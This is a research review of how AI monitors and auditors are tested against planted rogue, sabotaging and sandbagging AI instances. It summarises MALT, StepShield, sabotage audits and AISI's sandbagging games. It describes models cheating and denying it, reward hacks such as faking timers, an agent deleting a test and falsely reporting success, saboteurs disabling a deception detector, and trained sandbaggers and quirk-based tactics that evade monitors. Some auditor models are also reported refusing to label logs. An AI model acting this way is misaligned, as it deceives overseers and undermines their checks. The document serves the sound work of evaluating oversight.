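Testers label each instance as rogue or innocent before the enforcer acts, but a live instance's behavior can make its label wrong. A planted rogue may refuse its instructions, fail at its task or never encounter the opportunity the testers planned. An innocent control may break the rules without prompting. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models AISI tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks. Most would not admit it when asked,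 so testers can't check their controls by questioning them.

Mislabelled instances can change an enforcer's score substantially. Suppose testers plant 100 rogues and 100 innocent controls, but 20 of the rogues never do anything wrong and eight of the controls cheat. The enforcer acts against 72 of the 80 rogues that misbehave, six of the eight controls that cheat, and three of the 92 controls that behave well. It doesn't act against any of the 20 rogues that do nothing wrong.

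| Labels based on | Catch rate | Wrongful-action rate |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers planned | 72 of 100 (72%) | 9 of 100 (9%) |
| What each instance did | 78 of 88 (89%) | 3 of 112 (3%) |

The enforcer looks mediocre by the testers' plan and rather good by what happened. For an enforcer that acts on conduct, the second row is fairer. (An auditor looking for hidden objectives should get no credit for passing the idle rogues if they really had such an objective.)

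When testers correct the labels, they should check every instance by the same rule, without knowing what the enforcer decided. If they recheck only the controls that the enforcer acted against, as is natural, they will bias the results in its favor. In this example, they would clear it of six apparent mistakes, but the two cheats it overlooked would stay in the record as innocents it had rightly left alone.

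Testers can also catch many of these problems before the test. If the test uses recorded transcripts, people can read each one and remove rogues that did nothing wrong and controls that broke rules, but the enforcer can then only flag misbehaviour, not stop it. If the test uses live instances, testers can do practice runs to see how often each design behaves as planned. But practice runs can miss rare misbehaviour. If a control breaks no rules in 100 runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 3%, and a test with 1,000 such controls might contain 30 that are actually rogue.

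Testers can make a matched pair by recording one run up to the moment before the violation, then continuing it twice, once with the violation and once without. Everything before the fork is identical, so an enforcer that acts earlier has no evidence to tell the rogue from the control. It may have guessed luckily, or it may be reacting to the task itself. Testers can avoid rewarding a guess by counting only what the enforcer does after the fork. They should also check for accidental differences after the fork. If the rogue versions are all longer, for instance, the enforcer may learn to flag long transcripts.

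Intent is harder to establish. Suppose an agent testing a new safety filter runs only the easy cases and reports that the filter works. It might be sabotaging the filter or just careless, and one log may not be enough to tell. When the UK AI Security Institute instructed a model to underperform deliberately on a complex task, the institute's monitors were less accurate than on simpler tasks. They may have confused deliberate failure with honest mistakes, which models make more often when the work is hard.

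Testers can spoil a test by trying to make a rogue harder to catch. If they delete every line in which it reveals its plan, the remaining transcript may be one that any honest but clumsy agent could have produced, and an enforcer that takes no action has hardly made an error. Testers can check for this by comparing the transcript with one from an agent that made the same mistake innocently. If experts who know what to look for can't tell the two apart, the pair does not belong in the test. Violations that testers can confirm from the agent's actions, such as copying a key or deleting a backup without permission, are safer choices.

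### Do planted rogues resemble natural ones?

Researchers who plant bugs in software have worked on a similar question for years. Many of them plant bugs to test fuzzers, programs that feed other software many altered inputs and watch for crashes. Comparing fuzzers requires programs with known bugs, and well-documented real bugs are scarce.

LAVA, a system from 2016, adds bugs to programs in bulk. It finds parts of an input file that a program reads but hardly uses, then adds code that crashes the program if those parts contain a particular number. Each bug comes with an input that triggers it, and LAVA checks that normal inputs don't cause crashes, so the ground truth is very reliable.

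Researchers soon criticized the bugs as unrealistic. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, noted that LAVA's makers had themselves said that much work remained to make the bugs more like those in real programs. LAVA's makers had since shown that fairly simple techniques could find all the bugs in its best-known collection, because the bugs followed a simple pattern. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) described LAVA's bugs as "solved" by modern fuzzers.

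In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) compared planted bugs with real ones. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The programs also contained at least 50 previously reported real bugs. The fuzzers found many planted bugs but none of those real ones.

The bugs' locations were part of the explanation. In three programs that also had known real bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that fuzzers usually reached within an hour. LAVA can only insert bugs along a path the program took in an earlier run, so they end up in code that runs often. Two of the real bugs, by contrast, were at least two functions away from the code that fuzzers usually reached within an hour.

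The planted bugs were also easy to find with a list of the fixed numbers that appear in the program. A popular fuzzer called AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs on its own and 655 with this list, called a "dictionary", because many of the numbers on it triggered the bugs. An enforcer that catches instructed rogues by looking for the words "side task" relies on a similar giveaway.

LAVA's developers and others had tried to make the bugs harder. Some newer ones trigger only when three parts of the input satisfy an equation, such as *xy* − *z* = *C*, where *C* is a fixed number. But several fuzzers got around this by setting some of the values to zero or one and solving for the rest. If *x* and *y* are zero, for instance, *z* only has to equal −*C*. People who try to make a planted rogue more cunning can easily leave a similar shortcut without noticing.

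Still, the score of zero out of 50 exaggerates the difference. The researchers had not switched on a tool that detects memory errors, and without it most of the real bugs would have gone unnoticed. Another 17 could appear only with command-line options that the tests did not use. The programs had also been through years of fuzzing, so the real bugs that were easy to find were probably gone. Bundt and colleagues mention a later experiment in which improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four known real bugs in one program.

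They also rejected the conclusion that planted bugs are useless. Such bugs are easy to make, plentiful and known to exist, which makes them good for comparing tools. Fuzzers that could work out what conditions an input had to meet did especially well, and one of them, QSYM, found the most bugs in 10 of the 16 newer test programs. Being able to work out these conditions ought to help with real bugs too. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) makes a similar case for another bug-planting system, which its makers found suitable for comparing the share of bugs that different tools catch.

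Another branch of software testing provides some direct evidence for this. Researchers make "mutants", copies of a program that each contain one small artificial change. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, compared mutants with 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Sets of tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults.

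Papadakis, Shin and colleagues replied in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that such correlations arise because some sets of tests are bigger, and a bigger set catches more real and artificial faults. Similarly, an enforcer that flags half of all instances will catch more planted rogues and more natural ones than a cautious enforcer, so the two catch rates will rise together even if the plants are nothing like real rogues. Testers can guard against this by comparing enforcers that have the same wrongful-action rate.

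Artificial faults can also be too hard to detect. The 2005 paper *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* found that mutants were similar to real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. An enforcer's score can therefore overstate or understate its true catch rate, depending on how testers made the planted instances, so they can't apply a standard discount.

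A ranking is more likely than a catch rate to carry over to natural rogues, but only if the better enforcer is ahead for a reason that also applies to them. AFL with its dictionary would have outranked AFL without one by more than 40 to 1, for a reason that had a lot to do with how LAVA makes bugs. The most practical safeguard is probably to use several kinds of plant. A scripted attacker, an instructed model and a trained one each have different giveaways, so an enforcer that beats its rivals on all three is less likely to be exploiting a quirk. Testers can also add recordings of agents that misbehaved without being told to, some of which are among METR's labelled transcripts. These were collected because somebody noticed the misbehaviour, so they probably include too few of the rogues that are hardest to spot.

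## How well do AI auditors and monitors spot planted misbehaviour?

When misbehaviour is visible in an agent's transcript, the best AI monitors catch roughly 80% to 98% of it and wrongly flag about one harmless run in 20. They do much worse when a model has learned to hide what it is doing, or when only a few transcripts among thousands show misbehaviour. Most of these tests score only what monitors flag, not shutdowns or other actions.

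### Reading transcripts of finished runs

METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of labelled transcripts, because it had no ground truth for checking the language-model monitors it was already using to look for agents that cheated on its tests. MALT has 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. Staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the runs by hand and found 1,014 benign and 1,676 with some behaviour worth labelling.

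The two main kinds of planted misbehaviour are reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by breaking the task's rules, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately does worse than it could. In one case of reward hacking, an agent asked to speed up a script that trains a model skipped the training and submitted a link to the existing reference model.

Each monitor read a transcript in chunks and gave a score from 0 to 10. METR looked at the cut-off where a monitor flagged 5% of the benign runs, about as many false alarms as its researchers could check during an evaluation. At that cut-off, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. GPT-5 did best overall.

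These two catch rates were measured on different kinds of examples. METR used naturally occurring reward hacks, because telling models to cheat had not worked well, but almost all the sandbagging was prompted. METR looked for natural sandbagging and found only mild signs of it, such as 32 runs in which an agent gave up with plenty of resources left. So it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which followed such orders more reliably than the other models METR tried, to sandbag without getting caught.

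Claude often mentioned its orders to misbehave in its reasoning, so METR had another model edit them out. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". The edited reasoning still states Claude's intent, which makes the sabotage easy to detect for a monitor that can read it. When METR hid the reasoning, the monitors got worse at detecting sandbagging. Hiding it made little difference for reward hacking, which usually shows in the code, although few of the reward-hacking runs had visible reasoning to hide.

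METR also tested whether monitors could cope with reasoning that was hard to follow. It had a model rewrite the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer, full of digressions or in a mixture of languages, and the monitors did about as well as before. But the example of vague reasoning that METR gave the rewriting model still contained the words "definitely should sabotage real thing". The test may therefore show only that monitors can spot a stated intention to sabotage when it is badly written.

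Misbehaviour that arises naturally often comes with no stated intent to deceive. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success, each in around 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, noted in its reasoning that most of the core functionality was intact, and then told the user that it had converted the tests. Nothing in its reasoning expressed a wish to deceive anyone. A monitor that had learned to look for statements of bad intent would probably have missed this.

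METR found MALT's natural cases by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and partly by having models classify transcripts. The collection therefore probably has too few of the hacks that models tend to overlook, which would make the 87% catch rate too high. METR did find a few obvious hacks by other means that its monitors had missed.

In one case METR describes, a monitor based on o4-mini missed an agent's cheating. The agent had to make a program run faster, but instead it tampered with the clock so that the scoring script measured a thousandth of the real time. The monitor gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had improved the program "without manipulating the scoring script, mocking timers, or exploiting the environment". A human who read only that explanation would have had no reason to look further.

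Monitors also rarely gave scores other than 0 or 10. This makes it hard for testers to balance catches against false alarms by moving the cut-off, because moving it from 4 to 7, for example, changes almost nothing.

### False alarms and refusals

A year later, Hall and Thompson repeated the test with newer auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

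Newer models can't be the whole explanation for the improvement on reward hacking. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking in the retest and had also taken part in the 2025 test, where no monitor beat 87%. The two tests may have used different transcripts, since METR published only 7,179 of its 10,919 runs. MALT also has only 103 natural reward hacks, so a catch rate of 87% has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 92%.

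The sandbagging figure rose only from 78% to around 80%, even though the newest auditors were far more capable than those of 2025. This may be because the remaining fifth of the transcripts contain too little evidence for any reader to judge them correctly.

Auditors raised more false alarms when they were set to catch more misbehaviour. OpenTools reports three false alarms for every two real catches, a ratio that depends heavily on how rare misbehaviour is. Hall and Thompson concluded that the models they tested cannot feasibly catch nearly every case but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

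Testers can estimate the share of runs that misbehave by correcting for a monitor's known errors. Suppose a monitor catches a share *c* of misbehaving runs and wrongly flags a share *w* of innocent ones. If it flags a share *f* of all runs, the share that misbehaves is (*f* − *w*) ÷ (*c* − *w*). For example, if a monitor with METR's rates for reward hacking (*c* = 87%, *w* = 5%) flagged 6.64% of runs, the estimated share would be 2% (1.64 ÷ 82).

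Estimating the misbehaviour rate from a monitor's flags works much better when misbehaviour is common than when it is rare. METR's 1,014 reviewed benign runs are enough to measure a 5% false-positive rate only to within about 1.3 percentage points. If the true false-positive rate were 3.7%, flags on 6.64% of runs would imply that 3.5% of runs misbehave. If it were 6.3%, they would imply only 0.4%. So a monitor tested on a thousand benign runs could not reliably distinguish a fleet with the misbehaviour rate Zhang found from one with a fifth of that rate.

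More controls would help if they were labelled correctly. MALT includes another 8,229 runs that METR presumes benign but has not reviewed by hand, and METR expects about 6% of those labels, or about 494, to be wrong. If all the mislabelled runs were reward hacks, a monitor with the same detection and false-alarm rates would correctly flag about 430 of them. Testers would count those as false alarms, and they would outnumber the roughly 387 real ones. METR sensibly reported its results on the reviewed runs alone.

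Two of the auditors that Hall and Thompson tried, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, produced no results because they refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have worked, but kept close to METR's wording so that the two tests would be comparable.

Testers should probably count a refusal as a failure to act, because a live enforcer that refuses to judge a rogue leaves it running. Suppose an enforcer refuses to judge 20 of 100 planted rogues and catches 72 of the other 80. Its catch rate is 90% if testers leave out the refusals, but 72% if they count them as failures. The gap could be large in practice if models are most likely to refuse to judge transcripts about hacking or sabotage.

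### How soon the alarm comes

A monitor that reads transcripts only after a run has finished can't stop misbehaviour during the run. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an alarm comes in time to be useful. It uses 9,429 runs by coding agents and marks the first rogue step in each rogue run. The violations follow 127 patterns, some drawn from security databases and others from misbehaviour the researchers had seen in agents at work. They include copying secrets to an outside server, deleting databases and installing hidden back doors. GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote the runs, which are between three and 20 steps long.

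Felicia and colleagues count a catch as early if the monitor first flags the run at the first rogue step or one of the next three. If a run turns rogue at step 8, a first flag at steps 8 to 11 is early, one at step 15 is late, and one at step 5 is a false alarm, even though the run later turns rogue. The Early Intervention Rate is the number of early catches divided by the number of rogue runs the monitor flagged at any point.

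The rate ignores rogues that the monitor never flagged, so a monitor that flagged only one rogue in 100 could still have a perfect score if it flagged that one in time. Multiplying the rate by the catch rate gives the share of all rogues that the monitor caught in time.

The main results come from 216 runs, half rogue and half clean, based on patterns not used to develop the monitors. The researchers compared language models with 847 fixed rules for detecting suspicious text in code.

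| Monitor | Catch rate | False positives | Early Intervention Rate | Share of all rogues caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 85% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 0.9% | 0.97 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93% | 5.6% | 0.93 | 86% |
| 847 fixed rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | 20% |

The rules flagged 93 of the 108 rogue runs, against 103 for GPT-4.1-mini, but they also flagged 84 of the 108 clean runs. On average, they raised a flag five steps before the agent had done anything wrong. Only about 21 of their 93 catches counted as early. A monitor that flagged every run at a random step would have done no worse, with an early-catch rate of 0.24.

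Felicia and colleagues tested a monitor in which rules screened each step and sent only the doubtful ones to a language model. This cut the cost by about three quarters, but the combination wrongly flagged 44% of clean runs and had an Early Intervention Rate of only 0.40, because the rules had often raised a false alarm before the language model could check the step.

The three language models caught almost the same share of rogues in time. Although o4-mini flagged only one clean run and the other two flagged six each, that difference could easily be luck with 108 clean runs, so o4-mini isn't clearly the best choice.

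GPT-4.1-mini did worse on a larger set of 1,278 runs, again half rogue. It caught 62% of the rogues and wrongly flagged 36.4% of the clean runs. Its Early Intervention Rate fell to 0.59, so it caught about 37% of all rogues in time. The fixed rules wrongly flagged 18.6% of the clean runs, about half as many as GPT-4.1-mini, though they had raised far more false alarms than the model on the smaller set.

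Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more because they had used the larger set's templates to develop the rules. This could well explain why the rules improved. It is less obvious why sharing those templates would have made the clean runs so much harder for a language model. Until that is explained, it is safer to treat the 95% catch rate as a result about those 216 runs than as a general property of the monitor.

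On the larger set, the monitor's Early Intervention Rate was 0.71 on runs of up to eight steps but 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20 steps, and real agents can work for hundreds. The monitor did slightly worse when it saw the whole history of a run than when it saw only the last five steps. A three-step delay is also too long for some violations, since an agent can delete a database in one step. Of the rogues the monitor caught, it flagged only 34% by the step after the violation began.

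The way the runs were written could also have helped the monitors. The model wrote each rogue run from the start to go wrong at a planned step. The researchers checked the earlier steps for violations, but those steps are not identical to those in the clean twin, so they could contain subtler hints.

All three language models in the table date from spring 2025, and current ones may well be better. The tested models had some room to improve even on timing. Three security engineers who read 100 of the rogue runs step by step reached a consensus Early Intervention Rate of 0.92. GPT-4.1-mini scored only 0.72 when agents raised their own permissions and 0.78 when they smuggled out data, although each figure comes from about 18 runs.

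### Auditing a whole model

Unlike an enforcer looking for a violation in a single run, an auditor deciding whether a model is safe to release may have thousands of runs to read and can miss the evidence among them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*.

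Researchers prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two were benign, and three were trained on transcripts of a model instructed to sabotage Anthropic's work. An AI auditor ran about 2,100 test conversations with each version, scored the conversations and wrote a report. Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which versions were saboteurs.

Bowman classified all five models correctly, giving each of the three saboteurs a probability of sabotage above 97% and both benign models a probability below 50%. An auditor who tossed a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 tries on average, so the result was probably not luck. But five models are too few to measure error rates. Catching all three saboteurs is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 29%, and clearing both benign models is consistent with a wrongful-accusation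 rate as high as 84%.

The AI auditor on its own exposed only one of the three models, the one trained on the most blatant examples. In its summaries and scores of individual transcripts, it almost always correctly identified the other two models' sabotage, and some transcripts even contained statements of intent. But its overall report left this evidence out, and the average scores of these two models looked no worse than those of the benign ones.

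Averaging misbehaviour scores across transcripts can make a harmless model look worse than a saboteur. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary transcript scores 2 and one with a blatant act of sabotage scores 10. Ten sabotage transcripts among 2,100 raise the average by 80 ÷ 2,100, or about 0.04. If a benign but erratic model does something mildly odd in 5% of its transcripts, and each of these scores 4, its average rises by 0.10.

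The benign models in the test were erratic and misbehaved more than Anthropic's released version of Sonnet 4.5. The AI auditor would have succeeded on its own if the comparison had been with that version. This partly excuses the auditor's failure, but a real audit may not have such a well-behaved model for comparison.

Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. In one, the model had to repair a crashing service that monitored other AIs for deception. It emptied the service's list of deceptive phrases to detect and reported the problem fixed. In another, the model correctly refused to release an AI system without authorisation, so a monitor that saw only its actions would have found nothing wrong. But in its reasoning, the model mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage and considered whether passing a possible test would earn it more freedom later.

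An automated auditor can't condemn every model that produces one terrible transcript, because a benign model that produces something resembling sabotage once in every 1,000 transcripts has an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 2,100. One of the benign models did give a clearly false and misleading report while playing the part of a monitor. Bowman treated this as a warning sign, looked for more clear examples and found none. An automated auditor probably needs to copy this follow-up search more than any other step.

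The main limitation is that nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. Treutlein and colleagues expected a model whose sabotage always looked like an honest mistake to be much harder to catch. An auditor might have to compare that model's average performance across many tasks, and the researchers had not seen their automated auditors do this effectively.

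Training may produce better auditors, but it carries risks. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor to investigate models with planted behaviours. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings when rewarded for them, and when it was rewarded for detecting the planted behaviour, it also learned to announce conclusions it had not established.

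Rosu and Wang fixed most of this with two changes. They had a judge compare pairs of investigations instead of scoring each alone, and they made half the practice targets benign. Claude Haiku 4.5 then matched the much larger Opus 4.6 on their overall measure, and its score for avoiding false accusations stayed above 99%. Without the benign targets, false positives did not stay low, so an auditor needs such targets in its training as well as in its test.

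### Models that hide what they can do

*Pre-deployment auditing* left open what happens when the planted model conceals its behaviour. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2025 with the research group FAR.AI as a collaborator, examined this in a contest, with discouraging results. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests while the rest were benign. Models of either kind could have harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team tried ten ways to work out which models were sandbagging, and on what.

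People and automated tools both failed to spot the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, and prompts designed to get a model to admit what it was doing also failed. The first team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate weaker models so closely that they gave no obvious hints.

The contrast with MALT, where monitors caught about 80% of sandbagging from transcripts, probably comes from how each group planted the behaviour. MALT's models were following an order to sandbag and often wrote about it, while AISI's were trained to sandbag and had no need to mention it. AISI suggested that its models might be harder to detect than real sandbaggers, because a genuinely deceptive model would probably have to reason about when to underperform. Real sandbaggers may therefore be harder to detect than MALT's but easier than AISI's.

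In the first stage of the game, the second team had more success with probes of the models' internal activity, which were somewhat effective. The first team then used the harmless quirks to set the probes off on benign models. After enough false positives, the second team no longer trusted the probes even when they were right. A rogue instance could use the same tactic against an enforcer by filling its surroundings with odd but innocent activity.

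The most powerful method was to train the suspect model on a correct answer from the test itself, and a single example restored full performance in every sandbagger. The benign models improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. Training on a related test exposed some sandbaggers, but not those that underperformed selectively.

The training removes the sandbagging whether or not anyone has detected it, which helps people who only want to know what a model can do. It is less useful to an enforcer that has to decide whether the model had been deceptive. It also requires the ability to retrain the model, which outside testers often lack, and an example of a perfect answer, which many open-ended tasks don't have.

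### Malicious agents inside a group

Agents often work in teams, and a malicious message to one of them can spread to the rest. Some defences map which agents talk to each other and look for suspicious patterns from one round of messages to the next. This works much better for teams that take turns than for teams whose agents each work at their own pace, because then there are no rounds to compare.

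*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AcMAS, a detector that uses each agent's internal activity instead of the map. It first records agents' internal activity during normal work and averages these records into a single reference pattern. During a real task, it measures the angle between each agent's activity pattern and the reference, and flags any agent whose angle exceeds a set limit.

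The researchers compared detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags raised on compromised agents) and the catch rate. On stealthy attacks, AcMAS scored 0.94 when agents took turns and 0.93 when they did not. Detectors based on the map scored 0.72 and 0.38, respectively. The advantage held in teams of eight to 80 agents, with up to 40% of them under attack.

Detectors that make different mistakes can have the same F1 of 0.94. One could catch 94% of compromised agents with 94% precision, while another could catch all of them with 89% precision, so that about one in nine of its flags would fall on an innocent agent. F1 also falls when compromised agents are rarer, because precision falls even if the detector hasn't changed.

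When AcMAS flags an agent, it shifts the agent's internal activity part of the way back towards the normal pattern and lets it continue. Most earlier defences isolate the suspect, which can ruin the team's work if the suspect had an important job. With AcMAS, teams completed 97% of their tasks, compared with 83% under the defences that isolate agents, and attacks succeeded 3% of the time. Wrongly adjusting an innocent agent might do less damage than wrongly shutting it down, since the agent can continue its work.

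The method needs access to the internal activity of every agent, so an enforcer could not use it on a rogue running on somebody else's servers. It also treats unusual activity as a sign of attack. AISI's first team used harmless quirks to produce false positives, which suggests that an attacker could mislead such a detector by making innocent agents behave strangely.

### Do monitors spare their own kind?

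A monitor might go easier on an offender that runs on the same model or comes from the same company. Hall and Thompson were starting to study this in October 2026. The tests described above offer some hints, but they were mostly designed to answer other questions.

METR came closest to testing whether monitors favour models from their own family. It gave its sandbagging monitors the name of the model that had produced each transcript, and their performance did not change. This is weak evidence against a bias triggered by the model's name. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced all the prompted sandbagging, so an OpenAI monitor was always judging a competitor's model. A monitor might also recognise its own family's style without being given a name, or accept an excuse because it would have reasoned the same way.

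Monitors based on Claude did rather poorly on MALT. METR had used the same prompt for every monitor without tuning it, and suspected that the prompt did not suit Claude. The result might also look like leniency, because the sandbaggers were Claude models too.

In the saboteur audit, Treutlein and colleagues made all three saboteurs from one model and used that same model to grade how often each committed sabotage. The grader found blatant sabotage by every saboteur and none by the benign models, so it did not overlook all sabotage by models derived from it. Without a second grader from another company, however, there is no way to tell how much it missed.

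Hall and Thompson note that in the Hugging Face investigation, METR's analyst agents often accepted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Few of the attackers ran on the same model as the analysts, so this looks more like a general tendency to believe what they read than favouritism towards their own model. If so, replacing the monitor with one from another company might not help.

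Testers can separate these explanations by having monitors from two companies judge rogues built on both companies' models. Suppose company A's monitor catches 70 of 100 rogues built on A's model and 80 of 100 built on B's. The gap could reflect favouritism, or A's rogues could be harder to catch. If B's monitor catches 72 of A's rogues and 83 of B's, then A's rogues are harder to catch. If B's monitor instead catches 85 of A's and 78 of B's, each monitor does worse on its own company's rogues, and the case for favouritism is much stronger.

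Even then, the cause might be a shared blind spot instead of leniency. Innocent controls can help tell the two apart. A lenient monitor demands more evidence before it flags a model from its own family, so it should also wrongly flag fewer of that family's innocent instances. A monitor with a blind spot would miss more of its family's rogues but still flag the innocent instances at the usual rate.

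## How are AI defenders scored when they act against live attackers?

A defender that wipes a computer or cuts a network connection can do immediate damage, unlike a monitor that only raises flags, and a live attacker may respond by trying something else. Testers therefore need to score the defender on a running system that includes an attacker and innocent users whose work the defender might interrupt. Computer security researchers have been building such tests for several years.

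### A simulated network with innocent users

CAGE Challenge 4 was a 2024 contest run by TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Entrants wrote software to defend a simulated military network in games of 500 steps. The attackers are called red, the defenders blue and the ordinary users green. Five blue agents each guard their own part of the network. Red starts in a contractor's network that nobody defends, so blue can never drive it out completely.

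Every machine has a green user, who works locally, connects to a service or does nothing. These users are innocent controls, but each action they take has about a 1% chance of setting off a false alert. They also occasionally open a phishing email, which lets red in. If zone sizes fell in the middle of the permitted range, the defended zones would have about 70 machines, and blue would see about 350 false alerts in a game if every user acted at every step.

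Monitoring runs automatically. When it reports something odd, blue can spend two steps analysing the machine for malware, three removing malicious processes, or five restoring the machine to a clean state. The machine's user can't work while it is being restored. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) explains that in an earlier CAGE challenge, removal failed once red had full control of a machine, but restoring still worked. Blue can also block traffic between zones in one step, which cuts off any user who needs that connection.

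Blue's other option is to set up a decoy service, which takes two steps. The green users are programmed never to connect to decoys, so the rules describe any contact as "an unambiguous indicator of red activity". Red's attempts to break into a decoy always fail. Red can probe a machine for decoys first, but the probe misses half of them and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. Honest agents on a real network may open decoys, and a defender that learned in the simulation to trust decoys completely would mistake those agents for attackers.

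### A restore that costs more than the attack

Blue starts each game at zero and can only lose points. The loss depends on where the trouble occurs and whether that part of the network is supporting an active mission.

| Zone | User's local work fails | User can't reach a service | Red disrupts a machine, or a user connects to a compromised service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 | 1 | 3 |
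| Restricted zone during its mission | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Operational zone during its mission | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Operational zone at other times | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The simulator also deducts one point for every restore. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found that the published tables leave out this penalty.

Suppose a false alert leads blue to restore a clean machine at headquarters, and the user tries to work locally during all five steps of the restore. Blue loses 6 points, 5 for the failed work and 1 for the restore. If red had been there and disrupted the machine once, blue would have lost 3. In an operational zone during its mission, blue would lose 51 points from the needless restore and 10 from the single attack.

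Restoring is much better if red is on the machine and stays there. Each disruption takes red two steps, so in ten steps red could disrupt the machine five times and the headquarters defender would lose 15 points. Blue can often do better by checking first. Analysing the machine takes two steps, long enough for red to disrupt it once. At headquarters, checking therefore risks about 3 points but avoids the 6-point loss from restoring if the machine is clean. A defender that restored a machine after each of 350 false alerts without checking would lose about 2,100 points, even at headquarters rates.

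### What the scores hide

TTCP ranked the entries by their average score over 100 games. The winner averaged −113.81 and the runner-up −118.46, according to Rice and colleagues, while a blue team that did nothing would have scored −6,592.68. KEEP came fifth of 14 with −193.68. It has become one of the two standard defenders for later research because none of the four teams above it released its code. The other, H-MARL Expert, appeared after the contest and scores about −130.

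KEEP avoided 97% of the loss that would come from doing nothing, but most of its actions were misdirected. Rice and colleagues recorded which machines red held at each step. Only 45.6% of KEEP's restores and 24.1% of its removals hit a compromised machine. KEEP made about 77 restores and 103 removals per game, so roughly 42 restores and 78 removals were needless. Red held about 19% of blue's machines at any given time, so KEEP's restores were more than twice as accurate as random choices, and its removals were only slightly better than random.

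The one-point penalty for restoring a machine accounts for 41% of KEEP's total loss. H-MARL Expert restores machines about half as often, which explains 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders in Rice and colleagues' comparison. Most of the gap therefore doesn't measure how well each one stops attackers.

Two defenders that carry out identical actions can get very different scores. If blue orders an action while an agent is still busy with the last one, the simulator ignores the order without an error message. If the order was a restore, it still deducts the point. Rice and colleagues demonstrated this with a rule that had information on which machines red held and ordered KEEP's agents to restore them. One version of the rule kept sending orders to busy agents, and the other waited until they were free. The agents carried out identical actions in all 100 games, but the first version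 scored −520 and the second −193. People testing an AI enforcer should record both its orders and the actions carried out, so they can tell whether ignored orders are affecting its score.

Small gaps between defenders' scores may also be due to luck. KEEP chooses partly at random, and its average score over 100 games has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If the leading entries' scores varied as much, the 4.65-point gap between first and second place would be very weak evidence that the first is better.

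### Training a defender on its score

Developers usually train these defenders with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. The reward is often the contest score, so a badly chosen penalty can distort the defender's behaviour as well as its ranking. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) tested whether simpler rewards produce better defenders, using a basic simulator, Yawning Titan, and a version of CAGE Challenge 2 in which one blue agent protects 13 machines.

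The standard CAGE 2 score consists only of penalties. At each step, the defender (blue) loses 0.1 points for each ordinary machine that the attacker (red) fully controls, 1 for each server, 1 for restoring a machine and 10 if red disrupts the main operational server. The simplest alternative gave blue a point for each step in which no machine was compromised and red was still in the least important part of the network. Bates and colleagues compared defenders trained on the different scores by counting compromised machines, including those that red captured and blue cleaned within the same step, which the standard score misses.

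In CAGE 2, defenders trained on the simple reward had an average of 1.29 compromised machines, compared with 1.41 for those trained on the standard score. The attacker gained full control of machines in the operational area 0.33 times per game against the first group and 8.12 times against the second. The first group also restored machines less often, even though their reward included no penalty for restoring. Bates and colleagues concluded that detailed penalties can lead defenders to adopt riskier strategies that their designers did not intend.

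The simple reward had drawbacks too. Red disrupted the main operational server, the event with the largest penalty in the scenario, 0.28 times per game, about nine times as often as under the standard score. In the worst 5% of cases, defenders trained on the simple reward had 3.11 compromised machines, compared with 2.02 for those trained on the standard score. Bates and colleagues describe simple rewards as lower-risk, which fits their Yawning Titan results much better than these.

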